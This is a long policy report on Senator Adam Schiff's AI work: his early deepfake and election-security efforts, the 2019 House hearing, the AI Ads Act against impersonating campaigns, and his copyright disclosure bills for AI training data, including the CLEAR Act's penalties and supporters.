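# Adam Schiff on generative AI, copyright disclosure and AI threats to elections

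## Who is Adam Schiff, and what did he do about deepfakes from 2018 to 2020?

Adam Schiff is a Democratic senator from California who has worked on artificial intelligence since 2018, first on election security and later on copyright, military command and public safety. His copyright proposals would make developers disclose the protected works they use to train generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video after learning from large collections of such material. He first took up AI because he feared that a foreign government would use forged recordings to interfere in an American election.

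Schiff studied law at Harvard, worked as a federal prosecutor in Los Angeles and served in California's state senate before he entered the US House in 2001. There he became the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the CIA and other spy agencies. He chaired the committee from 2019 to 2023 and moved to the Senate in December 2024.

During the 2016 presidential campaign, Russian hackers stole emails and documents from Democratic organizations and released them in batches. In the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), the transcript of a hearing he chaired, Schiff said his main worry during the campaign had been that the Russians would mix forged documents in with the stolen ones. A campaign that has to admit that nine leaked emails are real will struggle to persuade anyone that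 the tenth is fake, and Schiff thought that exposing the forgery later would not undo the damage.

Deepfakes extended that worry from documents to recordings. A deepfake is a video, audio recording or image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The name combines "deep learning" and "fake" and comes from a Reddit user who published software for making fake pornography, according to VOA's *House Intelligence Chief Presses Social Media Companies on Deepfake Policies*.

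Much of Schiff's work on AI consists of bills, and most bills fail without a vote. After a member introduces a bill, the chamber sends it to the committee that handles its subject. The committee may hold hearings, rewrite the bill and vote to advance it, or it may never take it up. If the full chamber passes the bill, the other chamber must pass the same text before it can go to the president. A Congress lasts two years, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsor must reintroduce it to try again.

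Members therefore like to attach their ideas to the few bills that Congress passes every year, especially the National Defense Authorization Act. For example, the Senate passed the Deepfake Report Act in October 2019, which then went to a House subcommittee. By June 2020, two senators were offering it again as an amendment to the defense bill, according to Defense One's *Deepfake Threats Would Get Annual DHS Look Under Proposed Law* (2020).

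### The letter to Dan Coats and the law that followed

In July 2018, Stephanie Murphy, a Florida Democrat, proposed an amendment to the annual intelligence bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 115–80* (Murphy, 2018) called for the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the spy agencies, to report to Congress within 180 days on how deepfakes could affect national security. A senior House member blocked the amendment, according to The Hill's *Lawmaker alleges political payback in failed 'deepfakes' measure*. On 13 September, Murphy, Schiff and Carlos Curbelo, a Florida Republican, asked the director, Dan Coats, for much the same report in a letter, which needed no vote but did not legally oblige him to answer.

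The three lawmakers feared that deepfakes could be used for blackmail and foreign propaganda, and could slowly erode public trust. The Hill's *House lawmakers urge top intel official to probe national security threat* quotes their warning that deepfakes could weaken people's belief in recordings "as objective depictions of reality." Ten months later, VOA reported that no well-made deepfake had yet had major political consequences in the United States.

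Deepfakes were already hurting people in another way. VICE's *Lawmakers Demand Intelligence Community Release a Report on Deepfakes* argued that they might be a more serious threat to consent and people's ownership of their own bodies than to democracy. Schiff's letter treated deepfakes as a matter for the intelligence agencies, so it mostly didn't address that harm.

Congress turned the request into law fifteen months later, in section 5709 of the defense act for fiscal 2020. The table compares the lawmakers' requests, as listed in FedScoop's *Congress wants the Intelligence Community to weigh in on how to counter 'deepfakes'*, with the duties now in the U.S. Code.

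| Request in September 2018 | Duty under section 5709 |
|---|---|
| How foreign actors could use deepfakes | The same, with a separate assessment of China's and Russia's technical abilities |
| Confirmed or suspected uses so far | Current foreign use, and past efforts by China and Russia |
| Countermeasures | Technologies to deter, detect and trace fakes, with their drawbacks and privacy risks |
| Which agencies are responsible | The offices that have or should have the lead, and how quickly and reliably they can spot a fake |
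| What Congress could do | Whether the agencies need more legal powers, money or specialists |
| A version for the public | An unclassified report to the intelligence committees, with no duty to publish it |
| Delivery by 14 December 2018 | Delivery within 180 days of 20 December 2019 |

As written, the law met nearly all the requests in the letter. It fell short on publication, and it narrowed the question about Congress to the agencies' own needs. It also went further than the letter in one respect that mattered to Schiff. The director must notify the intelligence committees each time there is credible evidence that a foreign entity has tried or will try to target American elections with a deepfake, provided the agencies can attribute the attempt. The law also requires annual updates after the first report.

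Murphy deserves most of the credit for section 5709. Its text closely follows *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 116–22* (Murphy, 2019), which she offered with Yvette Clarke of New York. Schiff, as chairman, sponsored the intelligence bill it amended and spoke for the amendment on the floor on 16 July 2019. He told the House that a well-timed fake could be devastating during an election or a tense diplomatic standoff (Congressional Record, *Damon Paul Nelson and Matthew Young Pollard Intelligence Authorization Act*, 2019). His bill also contained a prize competition for deepfake research. The House passed the bill the next day by 397 to 31 (LegiScan, *US HB3494*, 2019), and Congress then added the intelligence provisions to the defense act, which passed the Senate by 86 to 8 and the House by 377 to 48 (WilmerHale, *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law*, 2019).

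It is unclear whether the report arrived on time. Section 5709 calls for "updated" assessments and recommendations on several points in the 2018 letter, which suggests that the agencies had already given Congress a first answer, perhaps a classified one. Rob Miller filed a public records request for the section 5709 report, and the director's office told him that about 575 cases were ahead of his. The request's page on MuckRock, a site for such requests, lists a due date of January 2023 and still shows the request as awaiting a response.

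Another gap in the law is that section 5709 covers only foreign forgers, though the three lawmakers had also worried about domestic ones. According to The Hill, the next year's defense act called for a yearly Homeland Security report that would also cover fraud, harm to vulnerable groups and violations of civil rights law.

### The hearing of 13 June 2019

Five months after he became chairman, Schiff held a public hearing on deepfakes. He opened with clips in which a clone of a journalist's voice fooled the journalist's mother, software controlled the movements of a person's head, and Senator Elizabeth Warren's face appeared on the body of the comedian Kate McKinnon. He then asked his colleagues to pick out the fakes among four portraits, all of which were fake.

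Schiff offered three scenarios for 2020 and after. In the first, a state-backed group tries to swing an election with a deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe. In the second, a lone hacker claims to have stolen audio of a conversation between two world leaders that never took place. In the third, a troll farm, which floods social media with posts under false identities, uses text-generating software to write false news stories faster than journalists can check them.

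Schiff also raised the opposite danger, the "liar's dividend." Danielle Citron, a law professor then at the University of Maryland and one of the day's four witnesses, had coined the phrase with her colleague Bobby Chesney. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a deepfake. Citron said this was already happening, and cited President Trump's denial of the "Access Hollywood" tape. She wanted schools and public campaigns to teach people about both deepfakes and these false denials. Schiff asked how to do that without making people distrust everything, which would help the liars. No witness had a full answer, though Clint Watts, who studied influence operations at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, thought the FBI's and CIA's unclassified training in judging sources could be adapted for the public. Watts worried more about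 older people new to social media than about the young.

The most prominent example was a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that someone had slowed down in May so that she seemed to slur her words. It drew millions of views on Facebook within 48 hours. Schiff called it a "cheapfake," a crude manual edit that, unlike a deepfake, needs no AI. YouTube removed the clip for breaking its policies. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that posting false information did not break his company's rules. Facebook left the clip up, but labeled it false and slowed its spread after fact-checkers had judged it.

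Schiff asked how many of the people who had watched the clip would ever learn the truth. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, said a tiny minority would, because corrections don't spread as far as the original. If Clark was right, labeling a clip after it has spread does little for most of the people it deceived.

David Doermann of the University at Buffalo had started the media-forensics program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said that with the right hardware, he could tell with high confidence in 15 or 20 minutes whether a single video was fake. Checking everything that people upload was much harder, because simple compression can destroy the traces that investigators rely on, and forgers far outnumbered the people trying to detect fakes. Doermann wanted platforms to run detection before a post spreads, attach warnings, and accept a short delay like the one broadcasters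 use on live television. He also wanted journalists and ordinary users to have the detection tools. Clark suggested that companies share detection methods as they already share information about cyberattacks, and that the government track the technology by measuring progress in published research.

Watts focused more on proving that genuine footage is authentic. He proposed digital signatures that show when and where a camera recorded its footage. If a false rumor spread about an American base, officials could turn on the cameras there to show that nothing was happening. Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, pointed out that an adversary could fake the camera feed too. Watts agreed that the plan depended on the signatures, which were not ready.

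Schiff asked what a proportionate response would be if Russia released a deepfake of Joe Biden. Watts recommended refuting it quickly, then using cyber operations and sanctions, including sanctions on individual hackers and propagandists to discourage the best of them from working for hostile governments. Watts also wanted Congress to forbid American officials to make or spread manipulated content.

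Citron, a legal scholar, had limited expectations of the law. She described Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whose face unknown people had put into a pornographic video after she wrote about politics. People then threatened Ayyub with rape and published her home address, and she withdrew from online life for months. A victim in the United States can sue for defamation or emotional distress, but suits are expensive and the victim must first find the forger. Citron and another scholar, Mary Anne Franks, were drafting a narrow model statute against harmful impersonation. When Denny Heck of Washington asked how any American rule could reach someone abroad, Citron conceded that it could not.

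### Who should be liable, and who builds the filter?

Schiff first asked Citron whether Congress should end online platforms' legal immunity. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from liability for what their users post. Citron said courts had read the law so broadly that it protected even sites that encourage abuse. She proposed keeping the immunity, but only for a service "that engages in reasonable content moderation practices." A court would judge the company's practices as a whole, not its individual decisions about posts.

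Clark doubted that such controls would work, because users would move to new platforms built to evade the rules. Doermann thought it was too late to restore anything like an editor's role. Schiff did not commit himself, and the intelligence bill he took to the floor a month later did not change Section 230.

Devin Nunes of California, the committee's senior Republican, objected that platforms' filters reflected the politics of the people who built them. "Most of the time it is conservatives who get banned," he said, while videos attacking Republicans stayed up. He brought no figures, so the hearing did little to settle whether he was right. His second objection holds even if the filters are unbiased, because any rule that makes immunity conditional on reasonable moderation requires somebody to decide what is reasonable. Citron replied that courts do this daily in negligence cases, and that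 a decade of moderation had produced workable standards. She added that software could not yet find deepfakes reliably enough for automatic filtering. She had in mind a review of clips after users report them or when they start to go viral.

Clark later proposed open technical standards, written mainly by academics and open to outside audit, to make the judgment less political. These would help decide whether a clip is synthetic but not whether it should come down, and on that second question the objections crossed party lines. Citron had said that platforms should have removed the Pelosi video. Himes called this one of the scarier things he had heard that morning, since a Russian agency and a humor magazine might post the same clip for different reasons. Watts took a middle position: he would label fast-spreading clips and send them to human reviewers, acting soonest on content that might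 set off violence or that concerned officials and elections. Citron defended a recent deepfake of Zuckerberg as satire, so even the strongest advocate of removal wanted decisions to depend on context, which machines and fixed rules handle worst.

Near the end, Schiff asked whether the best available proof might one day be a probability, such as a 75 percent likelihood of forgery, rather than certainty. Doermann definitely expected such cases and compared them to a trial in which each side brings its own expert.

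### Letters to Facebook, Google and Twitter

No platform had testified when Schiff wrote to the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter on 15 July 2019. He asked about their policies on deepfakes, their research on detecting them and their handling of the Pelosi clip. He wrote that he feared 2016 "may have just been the prologue."

The replies came on 31 July, and all three companies said they were considering changes. None had a finished policy on deepfakes. Facebook had consulted more than 50 outside experts and was weighing whether deepfakes differ from other false content. Kern reported in *Facebook, Google, Twitter Detail How to Address Deepfake Videos* that Facebook had taken more than a day to label the Pelosi video, a response Zuckerberg had already called too slow. Google said YouTube had removed the clip under its rule against deceptive practices and might revise its rules if it found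 gaps. Twitter promised to remove deepfakes that broke its existing election rules, and asked for leeway to protect parody and political commentary.

According to Twitter's figures in The Hill's *Social media companies consider deepfake policy changes after Pelosi video* (2019), the slowed clip of Pelosi had only 797 views on the platform. A second video, which strung together selected moments of her speaking, had about 6.37 million because President Trump had posted it. Twitter left both up. The second video drew its larger audience through ordinary editing and a famous account, and a rule about AI would address neither. Schiff said the companies had begun to think seriously about the problem but were "far from ready" to keep hostile actors from using their platforms as weapons.

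Facebook announced in January 2020 that it would remove videos that AI had produced by merging, replacing or superimposing content, if they would mislead an average person into thinking that someone "said words that they did not actually say." The policy exempted parody and satire, as well as videos whose makers had only cut words or changed their order. Fact-checkers could still review other videos, and Facebook would then limit their spread and warn viewers.

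Biometric Update's *House Intelligence Committee chairman praised Facebook policy on deepfakes* reports that Schiff called Facebook's deepfake policy "a sensible and responsible step" and hoped that YouTube and Twitter would follow. His reservations were that Facebook would have to find deepfakes fast enough to stop them from going viral, and that the policy did not cover cheapfakes.

Other Democrats criticized the policy more harshly. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, called it wholly inadequate because it would have done nothing about the Pelosi video. A spokesman for Joe Biden's campaign called it "an illusion of progress." Pelosi's deputy chief of staff, Drew Hammill, said the real problem was Facebook's refusal to stop disinformation, whatever tool produced it.

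The critics had the stronger argument. Facebook's removal rule did not cover the clip that had started the dispute, and it fitted Schiff's own scenarios poorly. A silent deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe doesn't falsify anyone's words, the hacker's forged conversation is audio, and the troll farm's stories are text. Schiff had noticed that the rule left out cheapfakes but still chose to encourage the company, at a time when he could do little more than persuade. By 2026 he was rejecting voluntary commitments from AI developers, and his office was promoting an AI Ads Act that would legally limit deceptive campaign material (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

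## What has he proposed against AI deception in elections?

Schiff's main proposal is the AI Ads Act, a short bill that would widen a federal ban on pretending to speak for someone else's campaign. Congress passed the ban in 1976, and its wording doesn't cover many of the people who can now clone a candidate's voice.

The U.S. Code's *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021) contains a general ban and a fundraising ban. The general ban applies only to candidates for federal office and their employees and agents, who may not fraudulently present themselves as speaking or acting for another candidate or party "on a matter which is damaging" to that candidate or party. The fundraising ban, which Congress added in 2002, applies to everyone and requires no damage, but it covers only posing as a candidate's or party's representative to collect money.

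The general ban therefore does not cover parties, outside groups and super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they stay independent of candidates. Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the consumer group Public Citizen who helped write Schiff's bill, was worried about this gap, PBS reported in September 2024.

The word "damaging" makes enforcement difficult even when the forger is a candidate. In 2013, Ellen Weintraub chaired the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. She wrote in *Additional Proposed 2013 Legislative Recommendations* (2013) that damage is often hard to prove and that having to prove it gets in the way of pursuing people who use fraud against campaigns. A forged endorsement of a popular policy, for instance, might mislead voters without hurting the candidate.

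### What the bill would change

The U.S. Senate's *AI Ads Act* (2026) would amend both bans to expressly include misrepresentation through content generated "in whole or in part" with AI. It would extend the general ban from candidates and their agents to any person. It would also add any "real or fictitious political committee or organization" to the list of those nobody may impersonate. At present, as Weintraub pointed out, someone can pretend to represent a union's political fund, or a group that doesn't exist, without breaking either ban. Finally, the bill would delete the damage requirement.

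The AI phrase would probably change the least. Public Citizen petitioned the FEC in July 2023 for a rule making clear that the ban covers deliberately deceptive AI content, and more than 2,000 public comments followed. The commissioners declined to write the rule in September 2024, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). They explained in an interpretive rule, which passed 5 to 1 according to the AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, that the statute already covered fraud by any means and that they would apply it to AI case by case. The interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), calls the statute "technology neutral" and puts AI in the same category as forged signatures. It also states that it binds neither the public nor the FEC, so later commissioners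 could take another view, whereas Schiff's phrase would settle the point in law.

In Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, co-president Robert Weissman accused the FEC of preparing to "punt" on a simple request. The think tank R Street praised the same approach because it regulates harmful conduct rather than a tool. Most of Schiff's bill fits that principle, since its second and third changes would apply to a forged letter as much as to a deepfake. Those changes follow the legislative language in Weintraub's memo almost word for word. In December 2024, the commissioners unanimously asked Congress again to expand the ban (Garr, 2024, *Commission transmits 2024 legislative recommendations*), though they did not put it among their four highest priorities.

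Schiff introduced the first version, H.R. 9639, on 17 September 2024. PBS named Republican Brian Fitzpatrick as a partner, and Right Now Oregon (2024) carried an announcement calling the bill bipartisan, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Ads Act* (2024) lists Schiff and 18 cosponsors, all Democrats. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Schiff introduced the same operative text in the U.S. Senate as S. 5135 on 27 July 2026, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, followed in the House three days later with H.R. 9985. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes one first. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) reported that the party was already thinking about 2027.

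### One clip from four sources

Suppose someone uses AI to make a clip of a Senate candidate promising to abolish Social Security, and passes it off as a video from her campaign. The table shows how the two bans would apply, leaving aside other laws such as defamation.

| Who makes the clip | Present law | Under the AI Ads Act |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's campaign | Illegal if the FEC can show that the matter is damaging to her | Illegal without proof of damage |
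| An outside group | Legal, unless the group is a candidate's agent or uses the clip to raise money | Illegal |
| An anonymous user | Legal, with the same exceptions | Illegal, but the FEC would have to identify the user |
| A satirist copying her campaign's style as a joke | Legal, unless the joke is a cover for fraud by a candidate's agent or a fundraiser | Legal if there is no fraud, though the bill has no separate exemption for parody |

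The answers are much less certain if the rival puts its own name on the ad. The FEC's test is whether someone fraudulently claims to act for another candidate, and a signed attack ad doesn't obviously do that, however realistic the fake. In its petition, Public Citizen assumed a broader reading, in which a deceptive deepfake of a candidate can count as speaking for that candidate. Schiff's bill keeps the old wording about speaking "for or on behalf of" someone, so it doesn't settle this dispute.

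That matters for Schiff's own best example, a deepfake of Jon Ossoff saying things he never said. Ossoff's opponent Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Georgia, made the video, and Schiff criticized him in an op-ed reprinted in his office's *In New Sacramento Bee Op-Ed, Sen. Schiff Calls for New Guardrails*. Schiff wrote that some of the season's ads came very close to the line or crossed it, but did not say whether this one crossed it. If Collins presented the video as his own ad, the FEC's test suggests it would stay legal under the bill.

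Schiff said his bill would not ban AI videos from Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor of California, or Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. He reasoned that the videos didn't pretend to come from opponents' campaigns or to show real footage. The bill, however, contains no test of whether footage looks real. Hilton and Pratt were also running for state and city offices, which federal campaign law does not govern.

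### Fraud or free speech?

The bill's supporters argue that federal law has fallen behind both the technology and the states. In *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, Holman said that about 30 states had passed laws against deceptive deepfakes in state elections and that Congress should protect federal elections too. Abigail Bellows of the open-government group Common Cause said that deceptive AI content can manipulate voters. Debra Perlin of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) said the bill would help guard against the use of AI to confuse voters. These statements show why deception is bad, which few people dispute. The better argument for the bill is the FEC's older one, that outside groups can do things candidates may not.

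The state laws that Holman held up as a model have done badly in court. Judge John Mendez struck down two California laws in August 2025. One required large platforms to take down deceptive election content, and Legal Newsline reported that Mendez found that it conflicted with platforms' immunity under Section 230. The other restricted the content itself and let anyone who received it sue for damages. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez held that this law discriminated by content and therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a government to show that it has a compelling reason and restricts no more speech than it needs to. The law failed that test, and Mendez called it "well intentioned but constitutionally infirm," according to MLex's *California law prohibiting deceptive election communications enjoined by US judge* (2025).

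Hawaii's law lasted until January 2026. From February of each election year until the general election, it banned people from recklessly distributing realistic fake ads that risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. A label could make an ad legal, but a video had to show the label throughout, in letters as large as its largest text. Offenders faced criminal penalties. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, sued along with Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post an AI image of President Trump endorsing Hawaii's Democratic governor and refused to label it. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for both plaintiffs. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Judge Shanlyn Park found that the law discriminated by content and speaker and restricted protected political speech.

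Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes is still in force, but the appeals court ruling that left it in place did not settle whether it violates free speech. The federal court refused to block the law in February 2026 because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Moreno (2026) reported in *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes* that a political commentator who also sued lacked standing because he had no injury that entitled him to bring the case. The social media company X has sued separately, and FindLaw reported that its free-speech claim could go ahead.

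WSJ Free Expression's *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine* applies the objection to Schiff's bill and warns of a slippery slope. It argues that a reasonable viewer can understand that a video is fiction even when it looks exactly like a real politician. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, by the law firm Wiley, attributes the defeats in California and Hawaii to the lack of exemptions for satire. The AI Ads Act has no such exemption either.

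Schiff replies that fraud is hard to prove, "and it should be." He wrote that parody has always been part of American campaigns and that nothing in his bill would change that. He has a good point, because Hawaii punished people for recklessly spreading a certain kind of content, whereas his bill would punish people for lying about whom they represent. Readers have mistaken Babylon Bee articles for real news, but that alone would not make its writers guilty of fraud. Still, the bill is safest if it is read narrowly and does not cover signed deepfakes. If the FEC adopted Public Citizen's broader reading, the bill would catch more deception but also look more like the laws that judges have struck down.

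### Who would enforce it?

Schiff wants people who make fraudulent ads to be held accountable in civil proceedings. His bill would leave enforcement mainly to the FEC, and would not add a new penalty or give candidates a right to have a clip taken down. Wiley says candidates can sue to have an ad removed in most states with deepfake laws.

The FEC could not have enforced the bill at any point since Schiff reintroduced it. It needs at least four commissioners to approve an enforcement action and has had too few since spring 2025. President Trump fired Commissioner Weintraub, and three Republicans resigned. According to Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, only two Democrats were left by December 2026, and the backlog had passed 300 cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The Senate scheduled a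 vote for 7 December on two Republican nominees who would bring the commission back to four members.

Enforcement would still be difficult with four commissioners, because every enforcement decision needs four votes. Two Democrats and two Republicans would have to agree each time, in an agency known for partisan deadlock. Even a well-run case would probably end long after the election the clip was meant to influence.

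Foreign operators are even harder to reach. The bill would apply to any "person," but a fine would do little to deter a hostile intelligence service. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, the two remaining commissioners, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), accepted that ordinary regulators were unlikely to stop foreign adversaries. They wanted intelligence agencies to identify and publicize such threats, which is close to the approach Schiff backed in 2019.

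Schiff's own argument has moved toward domestic politics. In 2019 he mainly feared a foreign forgery, but neither his press release nor his op-ed for the 2026 bill mentions a foreign government. Some of his allies do mention foreign threats. A supporter quoted in the 2024 announcement said the bill would help protect elections from "domestic and foreign manipulators." In a 2026 statement released by Schiff's office, Holman said some foreign governments were secretly paying social media influencers to repeat propaganda. Holman was supporting the PAID Act, a companion bill from Schiff and Mark Takano, a California Democrat. It would require influencers to disclose when a candidate or political committee has paid for a post.

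### How well do the warnings fit the evidence?

The clearest American case for the bill came in January 2024, when thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, said he had acted on his own. Unlike the FEC's general ban, the AI Ads Act would cover someone acting independently of any candidate. The Federal Communications Commission did fine Kramer $6 million under its caller ID rules.

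Schiff was right that such material would spread. By May 2026, according to Axios, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had made deepfakes of Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, and James Talarico, a Texas state legislator. Both videos showed the men speaking words they had actually written. In Maine, a group backing one Republican for governor ran an ad made entirely of deepfakes of a rival Republican, including one showing him holding bags of money beside Barack Obama. The bill would not cover a governor's race, and it would probably not cover the campaign committee's videos if the committee put its name on them. These examples show that deepfakes have become an ordinary campaign tool, but they don't show that deepfakes have changed the result of an election.

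The bill would also not cover deception in which nobody poses as someone else's campaign. For example, it would not stop an ordinary user from reposting the slowed-down Pelosi video without claiming to speak for her, or a candidate from dismissing a genuine recording of themselves as a deepfake.

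## What would his copyright disclosure bills require, and could AI developers comply?

Schiff's Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024 and its 2026 successor, the CLEAR Act, would require developers to tell the US Copyright Office which copyrighted works they trained on, and the office would publish the disclosures. Developers could probably comply for most books and commercial recordings, but nobody has a reliable way to do so for material collected from the open web.

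### Why creators want to know

Developers copy books, songs, pictures and web pages to train their models, often without permission, and rarely publish a list of what they used. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it, so a writer can't determine whether their work was used by questioning the model. Some creators notice only when the output resembles their work. The novelist David Baldacci told senators in 2025 that an AI system could generate storylines that ripped off his work (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*).

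Copyright owners have filed more than 150 lawsuits against AI companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026). Most depend on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, but the judge in Meta's case thought the plaintiffs might have won with better evidence of market harm. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had copied legal summaries to train a search tool that was not generative AI. Whether training generative models is fair use remains unsettled.

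Schiff's bills would not settle whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. Chauvet (2024) explained in *The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act* that the first bill would neither forbid such training nor require developers to pay for the works. If courts decide that training is fair use, a notice won't entitle anyone to a fee. It could still help a copyright owner who claims that a model's output copies a work, because the owner must show that the developer had access to the original.

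The bills would help less with pirated downloads, the conduct that cost Anthropic the most. Neither bill expressly requires developers to disclose where they got each copy or to list works they collected but never used for training. The judge held that training on books was lawful but downloading pirated copies for a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which the court approved in July 2026.

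### From the 2024 bill to the CLEAR Act

Schiff introduced the *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 9 April 2024. It would require anyone who creates or significantly alters a training dataset for a generative AI system to send the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, a "sufficiently detailed summary of any copyrighted works" in the dataset. If the dataset was public, they would also have to send its web address.

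The notice for a new system would be due at least 30 days before consumers could use it. Systems already available, however old, would need a notice within 30 days after the law took effect. The Register would place every notice in a public online database. Anyone who failed to file would owe at least $5,000, with no upper limit.

The bill had two gaps. A company that trained on somebody else's dataset without altering it would not have had to file anything. The bill also required the Register to write rules for the penalty but not for the notice, so developers would have had to guess how much detail was sufficient. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

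In February 2026, Schiff and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced a revised version, the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), in the U.S. Senate.

| | 2024 bill | CLEAR Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Whoever creates or significantly alters a training dataset | Whoever uses a dataset in training or releasing a model |
| Works covered | Everything under copyright | Works registered with the Copyright Office, and pre-1972 recordings listed there |
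| Detail | A summary of "any" copyrighted works | A summary of "each" copyrighted work |
| Deadline for new models | 30 days before consumers get access | 30 days before any release, even a free one, or any commercial use, even an internal one |
| Deadline for existing models | 30 days after the law takes effect | 30 days after the Register issues rules |
| Rules from the Register | On the penalty | On the form, content and filing of notices |
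| Who can sue | Not specified | Owners of the works, in federal court |
| Penalty | At least $5,000 | At least $5,000 for each "instance," up to $2.5 million per offender per year |
| Other remedies | None | Injunctions and attorney's fees |
| Public database | Yes | Yes |

The CLEAR Act covers fewer works than the first bill but many more models. *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators' Work* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes a notice before a model's "public release," but the bill's text would also require a film studio to file a notice for a model it trained only for its own staff. A hobbyist who gave a model away would have to file one too.

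Under the new timetable, developers of existing models would get the rules before they had to file, but developers of new ones might not. A company that released a model a week after the law took effect would have needed to file about three weeks before that date. The Register would then have another six months to explain what a notice should contain.

### What would it cost to ignore the law?

The penalty would be at least $5,000 for each instance in which someone "failed to submit the required notice," and a court could set it higher, up to a total of $2.5 million a year. One notice covers a whole dataset, so the most natural reading is that each missing notice is one instance. A company that released three models without filing would then face a minimum of $15,000. If each unlisted work counted separately, leaving out 500 books would be enough to reach the cap.

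The cap matters because training datasets are large. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). If a developer left 70,000 registered books out of its notice, $5,000 for each would total $350 million. The cap would cut that by more than 99 percent.

Infringement can cost far more than the CLEAR Act's cap. Under the Copyright Act, owners who registered in time can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The minimum award for 3,334 works would exceed the cap, and Anthropic's settlement was 600 times the cap.

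The comparison is limited because damages are for infringement, while the CLEAR Act's penalty is for failing to file and would apply even if the training was lawful. A developer deciding whether to file would still compare the two. An honest notice would give potential plaintiffs a list of works to sue over, while staying silent would cost at most $2.5 million a year plus legal fees. Shen and colleagues warned that developers might rationally stay silent under a California disclosure law.

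Injunctions could change that calculation. A court could order a developer to stop using a work until it filed the notice, and the cap would not limit this power. The bill doesn't specify how a developer would stop using a work in a finished model, and nobody can reliably remove a single book from one. Few large developers would risk an order to withdraw a model, but an order that only stopped future training would deter them much less.

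Owners would also have reasons to hesitate to sue. Snell & Wilmer's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026) suggests the bill may work as a "bounty," but it offers owners little financial incentive, since the penalty goes to the Copyright Office and the owner recovers only legal costs. An owner would also have to show that the developer used the work, which the missing notice should have disclosed.

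### Why unions, guilds and music groups support it

The CLEAR Act's announcement listed 34 endorsers, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, both branches of the Writers Guild, the Authors Guild and the main American music-rights organizations. Most want information as a step toward payment. In *Creators Praise Sens. Schiff and Curtis' Bipartisan CLEAR Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, the Authors Guild said that authors could find out when a developer had used their work "and demand a license." IATSE, the union of stage and film crews, argued that unlicensed training threatens its members' health care, pensions and future jobs.

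Some supporters were more cautious about what the bill would achieve. The Music Artist Coalition wants clarity, consent and compensation, but credited the bill only with providing clarity. The Songwriters Guild of America supported it "in principle" and hoped to help pass the best version. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents creators and media companies, welcomed the bill but asked for "appropriately crafted" legislation and mentioned only models offered to the public.

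Scientific publishers gave a different reason, that researchers need to be able to check an AI tool as they would any other research tool. Bria, the one AI developer on the list, says it trains only on licensed material, so it has less to fear from disclosure than its competitors.

Schiff said the bill would help make sure that creators "are fairly compensated," but it doesn't require payment. Chauvet described how a searchable database could lead to payment indirectly, by giving copyright owners leverage when they negotiate licenses. That leverage would shrink if courts ruled that developers don't need a license.

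### Which objections does the new text meet?

AI advocates called the 2024 bill impractical and unnecessary, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Copyright Bill Thrills Artists. Developers Call It Unworkable* (2024). They had a good case that it was impractical. Copyright arises automatically when an author records an original work in a fixed form, so the bill covered almost every recent photograph, blog post and forum comment, and no developer could have summarized them all.

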